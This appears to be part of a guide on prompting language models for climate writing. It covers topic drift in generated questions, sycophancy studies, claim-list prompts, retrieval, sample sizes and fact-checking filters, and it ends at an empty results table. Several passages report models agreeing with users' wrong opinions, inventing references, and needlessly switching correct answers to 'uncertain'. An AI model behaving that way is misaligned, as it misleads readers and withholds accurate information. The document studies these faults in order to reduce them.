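Bulian and colleagues used GPT-4 to generate 100 questions, starting from 129 Wikipedia articles. Of these, 35 came from the references in the main article on climate change, 46 came from Wikipedia's climate change category, and 48 covered climate change in a particular country or region. They kept only paragraphs longer than 500 characters, which left 1,969.

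The researchers gave GPT-4 each paragraph and asked it to write as many important questions related to climate change as the paragraph could answer. GPT-4 produced 15,265 questions, nearly eight per paragraph. Four filters then removed almost two-thirds of them.

| Reason for removal | Questions | Share of 15,265 | Filter's accuracy on 100 labelled questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not about climate change | 2,647 | 17.3% | Not reported |
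| Duplicate of another question | 1,188 | 7.8% | Not reported |
| Makes no sense without the paragraph | 552 | 3.6% | 97% |
| Too specific | 5,472 | 35.8% | 84% |
| Kept | 5,404 | 35.4% | |

(Subtracting the removed questions leaves 5,406, two more than the reported number.) At this rate, someone who needs 1,000 usable questions has to generate about 2,800.

Only the first row counts subject drift. The filter rejected more than one in six questions, even though the prompt asked only for questions about the climate. The prompt also asked for as many questions as possible, and the two instructions probably conflicted. An article on climate change in one country also describes its farming, politics and coastline, so the model will soon run out of questions about the climate.

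Bulian and colleagues wanted broad questions with several sides for their test, so they removed narrow ones, even those about climate change that might suit a school quiz. These narrow questions were the largest group removed.

The researchers sorted the remaining questions into nine topics and, within each topic, separated questions about causes, effects or predictions from the rest. They drew six questions from each of the 18 groups, then inspected the selection by hand. Checking questions one at a time cannot reveal that a batch leans heavily towards one part of its subject, as ClimaQA does towards atmospheric physics. Drawing evenly from the groups prevents this.

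### What 2,647 removals say about drift

The 17.3% is the share of questions that a filter rejected, which can differ a good deal from the share that were off the subject. The filter was a version of ClimateBERT, a small language model further trained on climate texts. Webersinke, Kraus and colleagues (2021), in *ClimateBert*, reported an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of about 0.99 out of 1 for telling climate paragraphs from others. But that test used 1,220 paragraphs from company reports, whereas Bulian and colleagues applied the filter to single questions. The developers warn in the *Model Card for distilroberta-base-climate-detector* that they trained the published detector on paragraphs and that it may not perform well on sentences.

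Single sentences are harder to classify than longer texts because they have less context. "Which provinces are most exposed to drought?" is a climate question if it comes from an article on climate change in Spain, but its wording doesn't mention climate change. *ClimaText* (2020) found that even neural networks could have difficulty recognising single sentences about climate change. In *Fine-tuning ClimateBert transformer with ClimaText for the disclosure analysis* (2023), a version of ClimateBERT adapted to sentences had a recall of 94% and a specificity of 78.6%. If these figures are taken at face value, it wrongly rejected 6% of climate sentences (the false rejection rate) and caught 78.6% of sentences on other subjects (the catch rate).

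If *N* questions include *T* that are off the subject, a filter with catch rate *c* and false rejection rate *f* removes

*cT* + *f*(*N* − *T*)

of them. Setting this equal to 2,647, with *N* at 15,265, gives the number that were really off the subject. The table does so for three pairs of error rates. The first roughly matches the result on company paragraphs, the second uses the rates for sentences, and the third supposes that the filter rejected sound questions more often because they were short.

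| Catch rate | False rejection rate | Really off the subject | Sound questions removed | Stray questions left in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 2,545 (16.7%) | 127 | 25 |
| 78.6% | 6% | 2,384 (15.6%) | 773 | 510 |
| 78.6% | 15% | 562 (3.7%) | 2,205 | 120 |

The rejection rate could also understate how often GPT-4 strayed. If the filter caught only half of the stray questions and wrongly rejected 1% of the sound ones, a third of the batch would be off the subject. Without a hand-checked sample of the rejected and accepted questions, readers can conclude only that GPT-4 probably strayed often enough to matter.

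### A newer count of a different kind

GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models may follow such a prompt better. The nearest recent equivalent is a 2026 study by Liu and colleagues, which compared climate benchmarks with real requests. They had GPT-4.1-mini label texts by topic and mark those with no plausible connection to climate change as irrelevant. It marked 4,645 of 50,991 texts (9.1%) as irrelevant.

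GPT-5-mini then sorted the remaining texts into 25 climate topics and placed another 4,085 under "Others", because they matched no topic clearly or weren't about climate change. Counting these with the texts already removed raises the share to 17.1%. The second prompt was stricter than the first, requiring a clear match rather than any plausible link. Some of the "Others" may be climate texts that the list of topics didn't cover.

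Neither percentage measures how often generated text drifts off topic, because most of the material was written by people, including news articles, IPCC paragraphs and questions from users. ClimaQA's generated questions made up only 7% of the final set, and Liu and colleagues didn't report how many generated questions their filters removed. The only evidence here is a count for GPT-4 from a filter of unknown accuracy, and there is nothing comparable for the models people use now. Anyone who needs a current rate will have to read a random sample of their own batch.

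### Near misses

A recipe is easy to spot in a batch of climate questions, but the off-topic texts that go unnoticed are usually close to the requested subject.

Some generated texts mention the intended subject but are about something else. For example, GPT-4 generated a question about why reactor number one at the Fessenheim nuclear plant had shut down on 4 August 2018. Nuclear power matters to climate policy, but the answer concerns an event at one French power station. Bulian and colleagues quote the question as an example of one that was too specific. If they ran their filters in the order they list them, the climate filter had already accepted it. Matching keywords would do worse, because words such as "environment", "sustainable" and "climate" are ambiguous, as Webersinke and colleagues point out. A search for "climate" would also match an irrelevant article about the investment climate.

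Generated texts sometimes contradict the claim they were meant to state. Russo and colleagues wanted examples of misinformation paired with good replies, to train models that help people correct false posts. They took 1,838 claims from the British fact-checking site Full Fact and had ChatGPT rewrite each as a social media post. Sometimes ChatGPT debunked the claim instead. Given the claim that masks cause dementia and hypoxia, it wrote a post that began "False info alert" and denied that masks cause either. In other cases the post kept the claim but ended with a hashtag that contradicted it.

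These are stance flips, and a check on the subject alone will pass them because the post is still about masks. The fault is also easy to overlook because the rewritten post is true. But in a set of false claims, a true post has the wrong label, and a model trained on it would learn to rebut a correct statement. Someone generating climate myths for a classroom exercise could easily have the same problem.

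A third group of texts copies the source. When prompted to paraphrase a claim, ChatGPT occasionally repeated it word for word. Such a text is on the subject but adds nothing to the batch. A filter that compares generated texts only with each other, as Bulian and colleagues' duplicate filter did, can miss a copy of the example in the prompt.

Russo and colleagues' annotators edited about 19% of the plain posts and 68% of a second set, in which the prompt also asked for an emotion such as fear or happiness. Those shares cover every kind of fault, including stock phrases and malformed hashtags, and there is no separate count of debunked or copied claims. Most of the edits were small. The annotators also discarded posts whose emotion made no sense, such as happy posts about deaths from a vaccine. Judging by the final counts, they dropped about 17% of the happy posts and only 2% of the fearful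 ones. Combining a fixed style with every item on a list will produce some forced texts, so it's worth removing the impossible combinations before generating anything.

### Measuring topic adherence

The usual measure of subject drift in a batch is a simple share:

topic adherence = number of on-subject sentences / total number of sentences

In *Controllable Emotion Generation with Emotion Vectors*, Dong, Jin and colleagues (2025) altered models' internal states to make their answers sound emotional, then used this formula to check whether the answers still addressed the question. They treated each whole answer as one "sentence" in the formula. GPT-4o-mini scored an answer 0 if it was completely irrelevant to the question and 1 if it "touches on some of the topics".

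Before any alteration, ten of the eleven small models scored between 93% and 99%. Gemma scored 61%, perhaps because the researchers used a version that hadn't been trained to answer questions. The high scores are weak evidence that the answers stayed closely on topic, because an answer needs only some connection to the question to earn the full point.

Suppose a publisher asks for 100 short texts on how warming affects hurricanes and gets the following hypothetical batch.

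| What the text does | Texts | Touches on the topic | Is about warming's effect on hurricanes | Does what the prompt asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how warming affects hurricanes | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| Explains how hurricanes form, with a line on climate at the end | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Advises readers on preparing for a storm | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Argues that warming has no effect on hurricanes | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
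| Copies the example in the prompt | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Discusses earthquakes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Topic adherence | | 99% | 70% | 62% |

The lenient grader rejects only the text on earthquakes. A publisher who saw only its 99% pass rate would think the batch nearly perfect, though 38 of the texts are unusable.

Even a lenient score can detect a breakdown. Llama 3.1's score fell from 93% to 32% when Dong and colleagues doubled the strength of their alteration. For ordinary prompts, a grader needs a stricter test. For example, if a text would still make sense with every mention of warming deleted, warming probably isn't its subject.

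Measured adherence also depends on whether sentences or whole texts are counted. If each of 100 texts has eight sentences and only the last is off the subject, adherence is 87.5% by sentence but 0% by text, because no text is entirely on the subject.

### Whether a model's earlier replies pull it off the subject

People sometimes generate a batch of questions in one long conversation by repeatedly asking for another. An early off-topic question then becomes part of the prompt for all the later ones.

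Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, tested how much a model's earlier replies matter, using real conversations on subjects from coding to science and creative writing. Four models, the strongest of them GPT-5.2, wrote the next reply from the full history and from several shorter versions of it. GPT-5 then judged which reply stayed closer to the topic of the conversation. Replies written from the user's messages alone stayed on topic about as well as those written from the full history, but removing the user's earlier messages as well made the results much worse. Conversations therefore seem to stay on topic mainly because of the user's messages.

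That comparison can miss gradual drift because the judge checked whether a reply fitted the thread, and the thread may already have left its original subject.

Huang and colleagues also looked for "context pollution," where material from an earlier reply wrongly carries over into a later one. Claude Haiku 4.5 found it in 14.3% of 729 replies by GPT-5.2, and in 39.3% of the 150 conversations. Much of this was reused code or repeated false facts. The most common type, with 39 cases (about 5% of the replies), was closer to subject drift: the model kept following an earlier reply after the user had asked for something else. In one story, the user introduced a new location and the model confused it with an old one.

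To check whether length alone was the cause, the researchers took the 96 cases in the three main categories, replaced the model's earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and generated new replies. The pollution disappeared in all 96. This is good evidence against length as the main cause, but it is less decisive than it sounds, because removing the earlier replies left nothing to carry over. Some cases might also have disappeared if the researchers had generated a second reply from the original history.

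Models show a stronger pull towards habitual patterns when they talk to each other. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates between models on 20 controversial topics. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversation settled into a pattern typical of that model, whatever the topic. Claude Haiku's debates tended to leave the subject for comments on the conversation itself, and its partners picked up the habit. But Ko and Geiping wanted to study style, so they removed the differences between topics before comparing the texts. Their main analysis therefore can't show how far the conversations strayed. Also, no one stepped in to repeat the question, as a human user might.

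*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) tested eight models for a related problem on coding, database, mathematics and other tasks. Spreading a task over several messages cut accuracy by 36 percentage points, and adding discussion that didn't change the task cut it by another 4.4 points. When the user raised a possible change and then rejected it, accuracy was 8.1 points lower than without the discussion, compared with 5.6 points lower when the user accepted the change. Newer models can do much better. GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 kept at least 85% accuracy in every multi-message coding test. The tests measured whether answers were correct, not whether they stayed on topic. The results therefore give some reason to avoid telling a model about subjects you have rejected, but they don't show that it would write about them.

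None of these three studies measured how often a conversation about climate change goes off topic, so the size of the risk is unknown. Generating each text in a new conversation removes the risk with little extra effort, but the model then has no access to its earlier texts and may repeat itself. Bulian and colleagues' method reduces repetition by giving the model a different paragraph each time, though 1,188 of the questions were still duplicates.

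## Writing the prompt and supplying sources

A writer who generates each text in a new conversation has to put everything the model needs into one prompt. For an explainer, the prompt needs a neutral question, the claim list, the certainty of each claim, the position to take, the length, the intended readers, and what to do if evidence is missing. Researchers have tested question wording on more than a hundred models, but the evidence for claim lists is indirect.

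### A weak and a strong prompt

Here is a weak prompt for the hurricane explainer:

> You are a climate scientist. We think climate change is causing more and more hurricanes. Write an accurate, engaging article about this with five references.

And here is a stronger one:

> Explain how climate change affects hurricanes.
>
> Make the claims below, with the certainty given in brackets. Don't add other scientific claims, figures or studies.
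>
> 1. Human activity has warmed the air and the oceans. [State as fact]
> 2. This warming makes the rain from hurricanes heavier. [High confidence]
> 3. Higher seas, storm surge and heavy rain together can worsen coastal floods. [High confidence]
> 4. Major hurricanes have become a larger share of hurricanes worldwide since about 1980. [Likely; write "probably"]
> 5. Natural swings in the climate can't explain this change alone. [Medium confidence]
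> 6. The share of Category 4 and 5 storms will grow as warming continues. [Very likely]
> 7. The total number of hurricanes has changed over the long term. [Low confidence; say that no trend is clear]
> 8. The total number will fall or stay about the same. [Medium confidence]
>
> State the findings plainly and take no side on climate policy.
>
> Write 180 to 220 words for adults with no scientific training.
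>
> Use only the numbered passages below as sources. After each sentence, give the number of the passage that supports it. If no passage supports a claim, write "source needed" in its place.

| Change | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|
| A question replaces "We think" | Agreement with a false premise |
| The prompt lists the claims | Missing findings and subject drift |
| Each claim has a certainty term | Overgeneralisation and needless hedging |
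| The prompt rules out taking sides on policy | A recommendation nobody asked for |
| The prompt sets a length and a readership | Padding and unexplained jargon |
| Passages and "source needed" replace "five references" | Hallucinated references |

### Asking instead of asserting

The weak prompt states an opinion before it asks for anything. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute measured the effect of this in *Ask Don't Tell*. They took 40 debatable yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships and health, and turned each into ten statements, such as "I believe that..." or "I am convinced that...". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to every version, and two judge models scored the responses for excessive agreement, flattery and three similar faults. Responses to questions scored near zero, while responses to statements scored 24 percentage points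 higher, and their scores rose with the certainty the user expressed.

The researchers then tried three remedies for statements. The study's regression coefficients imply roughly these odds of a more sycophantic score:

| Remedy | Odds relative to no remedy |
|---|---|
| Tell the model to respond "without being sycophantic" | 0.54 |
| Have the model rewrite the statement as a question, then answer it | 0.38 |
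| Have one model rewrite the statement and another answer it | 0.19 |

Separating the two steps probably works best because the second model never receives the opinion. A writer can skip the rewriting and get the same benefit by asking a question in the first place. But the test used subjects without right answers, and Dubois and colleagues didn't check whether the rewritten prompts kept the answers factually accurate.

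Language models answer factual questions less accurately when the user states a wrong opinion. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, put about 42,600 short factual questions to 14 open-weight models, with and without a user's opinion. The wording that reduced accuracy most was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was wrong, accuracy fell by 29 percentage points, to 28%. Part of that drop may not be sycophancy, because the question asks what "we" think and the user has supplied the answer. The next most harmful wording attributed the wrong answer to an expert in the area and cut accuracy by 16 points.

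Some details that people add to prompts made little difference to accuracy. It differed by at most two points between users who said they were experts and users who said they were not, and by at most four between answers for "a very important project" and answers for someone who was just curious.

Correct opinions raised accuracy in all 14 models, so deleting an opinion sometimes removes useful information. Once somebody has checked that information against a source, it can go in a claim list instead.

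Models tend to agree with an opinion stated in a prompt, even when a neutral question follows it. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat, and allowed only "yes" or "no" as an answer. Putting "I've settled on Luna" before a neutral question raised agreement by 24 percentage points on average, and 105 of the 106 models agreed more often. Many recent models agreed less with "Luna is the better choice, right?" than with the neutral question, but the same models agreed more after the plain statement. They may have learned to resist one familiar phrasing and not opinions in general. In a prompt about hurricanes, the safest course is to leave out the opinion. "How does climate change affect hurricanes?" is also better than "Why is climate change causing more hurricanes?", which contains a false premise.

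### Instructions not to agree

A writer can't always delete the opinion, for example when a model drafts replies to letters from the public. Telling the model not to be sycophantic is the obvious remedy, but it works unevenly. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, asked six models contested yes-or-no questions and added a hint towards one answer. They scored each model with

*S* = log₁₀(share of "yes" after a hint towards yes / share of "yes" after a hint towards no)

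A score of 0 means the direction of the hint made no difference, and a score of 1 means the model answered yes ten times as often after a hint towards yes. A plain instruction not to be sycophantic lowered the score in some models but raised it in others, including Llama 4 Scout. The instruction helped least when the user sounded most certain.

A longer prompt worked better. It added ten worked examples of a five-step answer, in which the model considers what it would say if the user had hinted at the opposite, and then what it would say with no hint. For confident hints, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 1.40 to 0.02, which means it went from saying yes about 25 times as often after the favourable hint to about 1.05 times as often. Claude Haiku 4.5 already tended to answer against the hint, and it did so more with the longer prompt. The questions had no settled answers, so a score near zero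 shows consistency, not accuracy.

An instruction can also make a model reply "uncertain" when it would otherwise have answered correctly. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, gave Qwen-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite 12,165 yes-or-no questions from Chinese web searches and let them reply "uncertain". When the user stated a wrong belief, the share of correct answers fell by up to 5.2 percentage points. Telling the models to judge independently raised Qwen's share by up to 7.2 points but didn't raise DeepSeek's or Doubao's, and some correct answers became "uncertain". A model with the same fault would add a needless "may" to a settled claim in an explainer.

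For chatbots that readers will argue with, *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* offers a fuller instruction that includes the line "Do not change your answer merely because the user pushes back". This line should have an exception for users who supply a source, because training models to resist pressure has often made them worse at accepting evidence, and a prompt might do the same.

### Listing the claims and their certainty

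In November 2023, Bulian and colleagues tested milder guidance than a claim list by adding a description of their eight quality criteria to GPT-4's prompt. The criteria included conveying uncertainty, but the prompt didn't specify which findings were uncertain. The table gives average ratings out of 5.

| Dimension | Basic prompt | With the criteria | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3.77 | 3.92 | +0.15 |
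| Specificity | 3.29 | 3.46 | +0.17 |
| Completeness | 2.72 | 2.97 | +0.25 |
| Uncertainty | 2.73 | 2.92 | +0.19 |
| Tone | 3.34 | 3.59 | +0.25 |
| Style | 4.33 | 4.10 | −0.23 |
| Clarity | 4.34 | 4.24 | −0.10 |
| Linguistic correctness | 4.43 | 4.29 | −0.14 |

The scientific content improved slightly, and the writing got slightly worse. This is worthwhile for a writer who will edit the text anyway, because fixing a clumsy sentence is easier than finding a missing fact. But the scores for completeness and uncertainty were still below 3, and the result comes from a single model that is now several generations old.

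A claim list should help more, because the model no longer has to recall the findings or judge how certain they are. Models judge certainty badly from memory. In the tests on IPCC statements, Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better when it could look up the certainty levels with web search. A prompt that contains the levels gives the model the same advantage, although those tests used single sentences, not whole explainers.

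The list should also include the limits of each finding. A general request for accuracy can't replace them, since it backfired in the 2025 study of medical abstracts. The strong prompt therefore puts "worldwide", "share" and "since about 1980" in the claim itself, so a checker can see whether the model kept them.

If the list contains a mistake, such as a wrong certainty term, the model is likely to repeat it throughout the batch. Seo and colleagues found that every model they tested gave fewer correct answers after a wrong suggestion, and the strong prompt also tells the model not to add anything of its own.

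### Naming the position to keep

The strong prompt rules out taking sides on policy. For an opinion piece or an edit, the prompt should state the position and how strongly it is held, for example "mildly in favour of a higher fuel tax, with doubts about its effect on rural drivers". A general request to preserve the author's meaning does little to prevent slant. Tsirtsis and colleagues included one in their system prompt, but every model they tested still pushed posts towards one side on most topics.

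Asking a model to check its own draft can backfire. In Liu and colleagues' tests of stance drift, self-checks by GPT-5.4 slightly raised the share of arguments that kept their assigned position. But when the model checked its draft as an impartial reviewer, arguments meant to agree moderately ended up on the opposite side in 25.2% of trials, up from 7.6% with the basic prompt. With more reasoning, that share fell to 1.0%. Turning up the reasoning setting, if the product has one, is therefore a sensible precaution when adding a self-check.

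Prompts can preserve some features of a text but not others. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), a study of rewritten personal stories, instructions to keep the writer's voice limited some changes, but the rewrites still contained fewer causal connectives such as "because". If the same happens when a model rewrites a climate explainer, readers may learn that hurricanes bring more rain without learning why.

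Instructions about what to include in a text can also shift its position. X's prompt for explaining posts has four guidelines, and Tsirtsis and colleagues measured the effect of adding each one to the other three. An instruction to include only context and backstory made Grok's statements about abortion posts more neutral, while an instruction to incorporate relevant scientific studies made them less neutral. Grok supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones by 24 percentage points, and the guideline about challenging mainstream narratives accounted for about 20 of those points. Someone who adds "cite studies" to a prompt about a disputed policy should check whether the text has become more one-sided.

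Tone is harder to control with a prompt. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four small or older models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews. GPT-4o-mini then labelled every original and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The label changed in 21.86% of cases, an average of eight results that range from 14.5% to 34.5%.

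The researchers tried 18 remedies for this fault and two others, overemphasis on the start of a text and errors in checking news. One remedy was an instruction to be an unbiased summariser who leaves nothing out and doesn't alter the sentiment. The table compares its effect on Llama 3 8B's summaries of product reviews with that of the method that best preserved the reviews' sentiment. That method changes the probabilities of negative words as the model writes, which most chatbot users can't do.

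| Method | Sentiment changed | Start of the text overemphasised |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 14.5% | 7.0% |
| Instruction to be unbiased | 15.2% | 22.9% |
| Changed word probabilities | 13.6% | 18.4% |

On the news interviews, 21.0% of summaries changed the sentiment with the instruction, down from 21.9% without it. Neither method reduced this fault much, and both made the emphasis worse. A writer who tests a prompt against one fault should therefore check for others too.

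The sentiment measure is crude. One reviewer of *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), another version of the study, objected that many texts mix praise and criticism but receive a single label. A fair summary of a mixed review could easily change the label from "neutral" to "negative". Another reviewer asked why the study had left out model families such as Gemma and Qwen. The researchers then tested a newer model from each family, and these changed the label of news interviews even more often, 41.9% of the time for Gemma 3 27B and 45.9% for Qwen3 4B.

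### Setting the length and the readers

The strong prompt lists eight claims and limits the explainer to about 200 words. That allows about 25 words per claim, enough for a finding, its certainty and one condition. A much longer limit leaves room for additions, and in the experiment on greenwashed company reports, holding the length fixed seemed to reduce invented progress. A much shorter limit causes omissions, which were the most common fault in the three- and four-sentence climate answers of 2023. If the writer cuts the explainer to 100 words, they should also choose which claims to drop rather than leave that choice to the model.

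The prompt should describe the readers and their knowledge, not the user's identity or opinions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that models agree inappropriately more often when the prompt describes the user. Describing the readers as "adults with no scientific training" is enough for the model to choose simple words, while "I'm a farmer who distrusts climate scientists" adds a view for the model to agree with. Opening with "You are a climate scientist" is also a poor choice, because that role raised GPT models' confidence further above the IPCC's in an earlier test.

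### Saying what to do when evidence is missing

If a prompt requires something the model can't supply, such as a web address or an image link, the model often invents it. Allowing the model to write "source needed" instead gives it another way to complete the task.

Reminding a model of the limits of its knowledge works less well. Alessa and colleagues tested three small models on pairs of news items from after their training, each with a true item and a negated version of it. A model scored a point only if it accepted the true item and rejected the false one, so random guessing would score 25%.

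| Prompt | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Phi-3 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 21% | 15% | 8% |
| Request to reason step by step | 22% | 15% | 3% |
| Reminder of the date when training ended | 18% | 10% | 2% |
| Request to state high or low confidence | 19% | 23% | 29% |

Only one result beats guessing, and only by four percentage points. Scores below 25% are possible because a model that calls nearly everything true, or nearly everything false, gets one item in most pairs wrong. With the reminder, Llama 3 8B rejected more of the false items (63% instead of 42%) but accepted fewer of the true ones (50% instead of 75%). It became more likely to answer "false" but no better at distinguishing true items from false ones.

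Asking for a confidence level helped the two weaker models, but the levels were not always informative. Llama 3 8B marked at least 98% of its answers as high confidence. Stronger models may do better, but asking the model to compare each claim with passages in the prompt is still safer because a person can check the result.

A model that is free to decline can also withhold correct answers. In the Chinese study by Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek without reasoning changed 18.4% of its correct answers to "uncertain" when the user stated a wrong belief. Each claim marked "source needed" is therefore worth looking up before it is deleted.

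### How retrieval works

The writer can copy the passages for the strong prompt from an IPCC report by hand. For a large batch, or for a chatbot whose users may ask anything, retrieval does this automatically. A typical system follows these steps:

1. Software splits a collection of documents into passages, often a few paragraphs long.
2. An embedding model converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
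3. When a question arrives, the same model converts it too, and the software finds the passages with the most similar numbers. Many systems also match keywords.
4. The software adds the best few passages to the prompt, with an instruction to answer from them and cite them.
5. The language model writes the answer.

Bulian and colleagues had GPT-4 find evidence for the key points of climate answers by naming a relevant Wikipedia article, scoring its paragraphs for relevance and keeping the best three for each point. In their experience, this worked better than standard searches by keyword or embedding.

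Climate researchers adopted retrieval early. In 2023, developers built ChatClimate by connecting GPT-4 to the IPCC's Sixth Assessment reports. Kraus, Bingler and colleagues connected an older OpenAI model to Google search and to ClimateWatch, a database of national emissions (*Enhancing Large Language Models with Climate Resources*, 2023). The model chose a source, received the result, and repeated these steps until it could answer.

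Kraus and colleagues described two examples of answers from a model that could search ClimateWatch and Google, but gave no error rate. When asked for Italy's average emissions between 2010 and 2015, the model found the table's columns, selected the six years and calculated 406.83 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, which is correct for the figures it had retrieved. When asked which European country had the most ambitious net zero plans, it searched the web and chose Finland because a page called the country's 2035 target "arguably" the world's most ambitious. That answer repeats the page's judgement, so a reader can't check it by arithmetic as they can the Italian average. The researchers also noticed that the model tended to search Google even when ClimateWatch had the data, although they had told it twice in the prompt to prefer ClimateWatch.

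### What retrieval fixes and what remains

Retrieval mainly fixes memory problems. A model with the right passages can use findings published after its training, copy a web address exactly and read off a confidence level. But it may still ignore or misread the passages. In the earlier tests, small models often kept a wrong answer after receiving a note with the evidence, and larger ones often misjudged the IPCC's confidence even when the prompt included the supporting passages.

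A model can cite a real source that doesn't support its sentence, and this error is easy to miss. The IPCC has high confidence that rain rates in tropical cyclones will rise, but low confidence that they have risen worldwide. A model could write "Rain rates in tropical cyclones have risen worldwide" and cite the IPCC's projection. A check for broken links would miss the error, since the cited passage exists and covers the right subject.

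Each step of retrieval can produce a mismatch of this kind:

| Step | Fault | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing documents | The most careful source is missing | The collection has the WMO page on storm trends but not the IPCC's own text, so "medium confidence" is lost |
| Splitting | A finding loses its qualifier | One passage gives a trend, and the next explains that the records are unreliable |
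| Searching | The words match but the claim differs | A passage on the number of storms comes up for a claim about their strength |
| Writing | The sentence goes beyond the passage | A projection becomes an observed change |

A writer can make these faults easier to find by asking the model to quote the words it relied on for each citation. Software can then confirm that the words appear in the cited passage, and a person can judge whether they support the sentence. The quotations add length, so the writer should ask for them in a separate list and delete it before publication.

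### Testing two prompts fairly

Many of the effects above are too small to see in a handful of drafts. Suppose 12% of the texts from an old prompt are defective, and a new prompt halves that to 6%. In a trial with 20 texts from each, the new prompt would produce at least as many defective texts as the old one about 35% of the time.

The number of texts needed depends on two kinds of risk. A significance level of 5% means a 5% chance of finding a difference when the prompts are equally good. A power of 80% means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two defect rates and *p̄* is their average, the number of texts for each prompt is

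*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to 5% significance and 80% power. For a fall from 12% to 6%, *p̄* is 0.09 and the calculation runs as follows:

- First term: 1.96 × √0.1638 = 0.793
- Second term: 0.84 × √0.162 = 0.338
- Square of their sum: 1.131² = 1.28
- Square of the difference between the rates: 0.06² = 0.0036
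- Texts per prompt: 1.28 / 0.0036, or about 356

The test therefore needs about 712 texts, with roughly 43 defective ones expected from the old prompt and 21 from the new. Smaller improvements take many more texts to detect. A fall from 12% to 9% requires about 1,640 texts per prompt, compared with about 130 for a fall from 12% to 3%.

The comparison is fair only if the prompt is the only thing that differs. The tester should run both prompts on the same model, with the same settings and over the same days, using a varied list of requests, because repeating one request 356 times would test the prompts on only one subject. If both prompts are tested on the same requests, the results form pairs, and a paired test such as McNemar's suits them better than one for independent groups. The tester should define what counts as a defect in advance, then shuffle the texts and hide which prompt produced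 each one before anyone checks them.

The person named as a text's author should be one of its judges. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) compared ways of reducing distortion among 769 writers, and measured how often they edited the AI's paragraphs and how often they preferred them.

The choice of comparison prompt can change the result. In Parikh's study, adding "right?" lowered agreement by 7.1, 1.4 or 17.0 percentage points, depending on which of three neutral questions it was compared with. Trying two or three wordings of each prompt shows whether an improvement depends on a particular phrase.

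Comparing the weak prompt with the strong one would show whether all the changes together help, but not which of them matter. To find out, the tester can remove one instruction at a time, much as Tsirtsis and colleagues did with X's guidelines. If none of the instructions matters and the comparisons are independent, six such comparisons at 5% significance have about a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95⁶). So if one instruction seems to matter, the tester should confirm it on a fresh batch before rewriting the prompt around it.

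## Filtering the output and checking the filter

Even a well-tested prompt produces some defective texts. A filter is a program, model or person that decides which texts to keep. Filters vary in what they check texts against, so they catch different faults.

| Filter | What it compares the text with | A fault it can catch | A fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject classifier | Texts on the intended subject | A recipe in a batch about hurricanes | A false claim about hurricanes |
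| Detector of known false claims | Labelled examples of climate myths | "The sun is causing the warming" | An invented sea-level figure |
| Claim-by-claim check | Passages from sources | A projection reported as an observed change | A missing finding |
| Stance comparison | The original text or the requested position | A sceptical post that now supports climate action | A false figure that supports the right side |
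| Link check | The web | An address that leads nowhere | A real page that doesn't support the sentence |
| Judge model | Written criteria | A missing finding that the criteria require | An error the judge would also make |
| Human review | The sources and the reviewer's knowledge | A misleading emphasis | A small error late in a long day |

Link checks and subject classifiers are quick, so a publisher can run them on every draft and save slower checks for the drafts that pass.

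Stance comparison is limited by how well a model can identify which side a text is on. In *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026), GPT-5.2 correctly classified 70% to 80% of arguments on subjects such as abortion, guns and marijuana. On abortion, its accuracy ranged from 70.6% to 79.0% depending on the prompt. A filter that rejected every apparent stance flip could therefore discard many texts that had kept their position. Having a person review the apparent flips is safer.

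### Checking claims one at a time

Leippold, Vaghefi and colleagues (2025), in *Automated fact-checking of climate claims with large language models*, describe a fact-checker called Climinator. It works in four steps:

1. **Split.** A language model breaks the text into separate claims. One passage in the tests, from a report by climate sceptics, combined the claim that droughts have not become more frequent or intense with the claim that rising carbon dioxide helps plants use water more efficiently.
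2. **Retrieve.** Software searches four collections for relevant passages: the IPCC's Sixth Assessment, documents from the WMO, and two sets of articles by climate scientists.
3. **Compare.** For each collection, a model compares the claim with the passages and gives a verdict with reasons.
4. **Decide.** Another model, the mediator, combines the verdicts. If they conflict, it sends questions back to the other models and repeats the comparison.

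Climinator rated the drought claim incorrect and the claim about plants mostly accurate, so a single verdict on the whole passage would have been wrong about one of them.

The system's 2024 preprint, *Automated Fact-Checking of Climate Change Claims with Large Language Models*, gives detailed results for 170 claims from Climate Feedback, a website where scientists assess climate claims in the media. The researchers grouped the scientists' verdicts into seven classes, and then into two, "correct" and "incorrect". The last two columns of this table follow from the published scores. GPT-4 worked from memory, and its row leaves out three claims on which it gave no verdict.

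| System | Accuracy, seven classes | Accuracy, two classes | Incorrect claims caught | Correct claims wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
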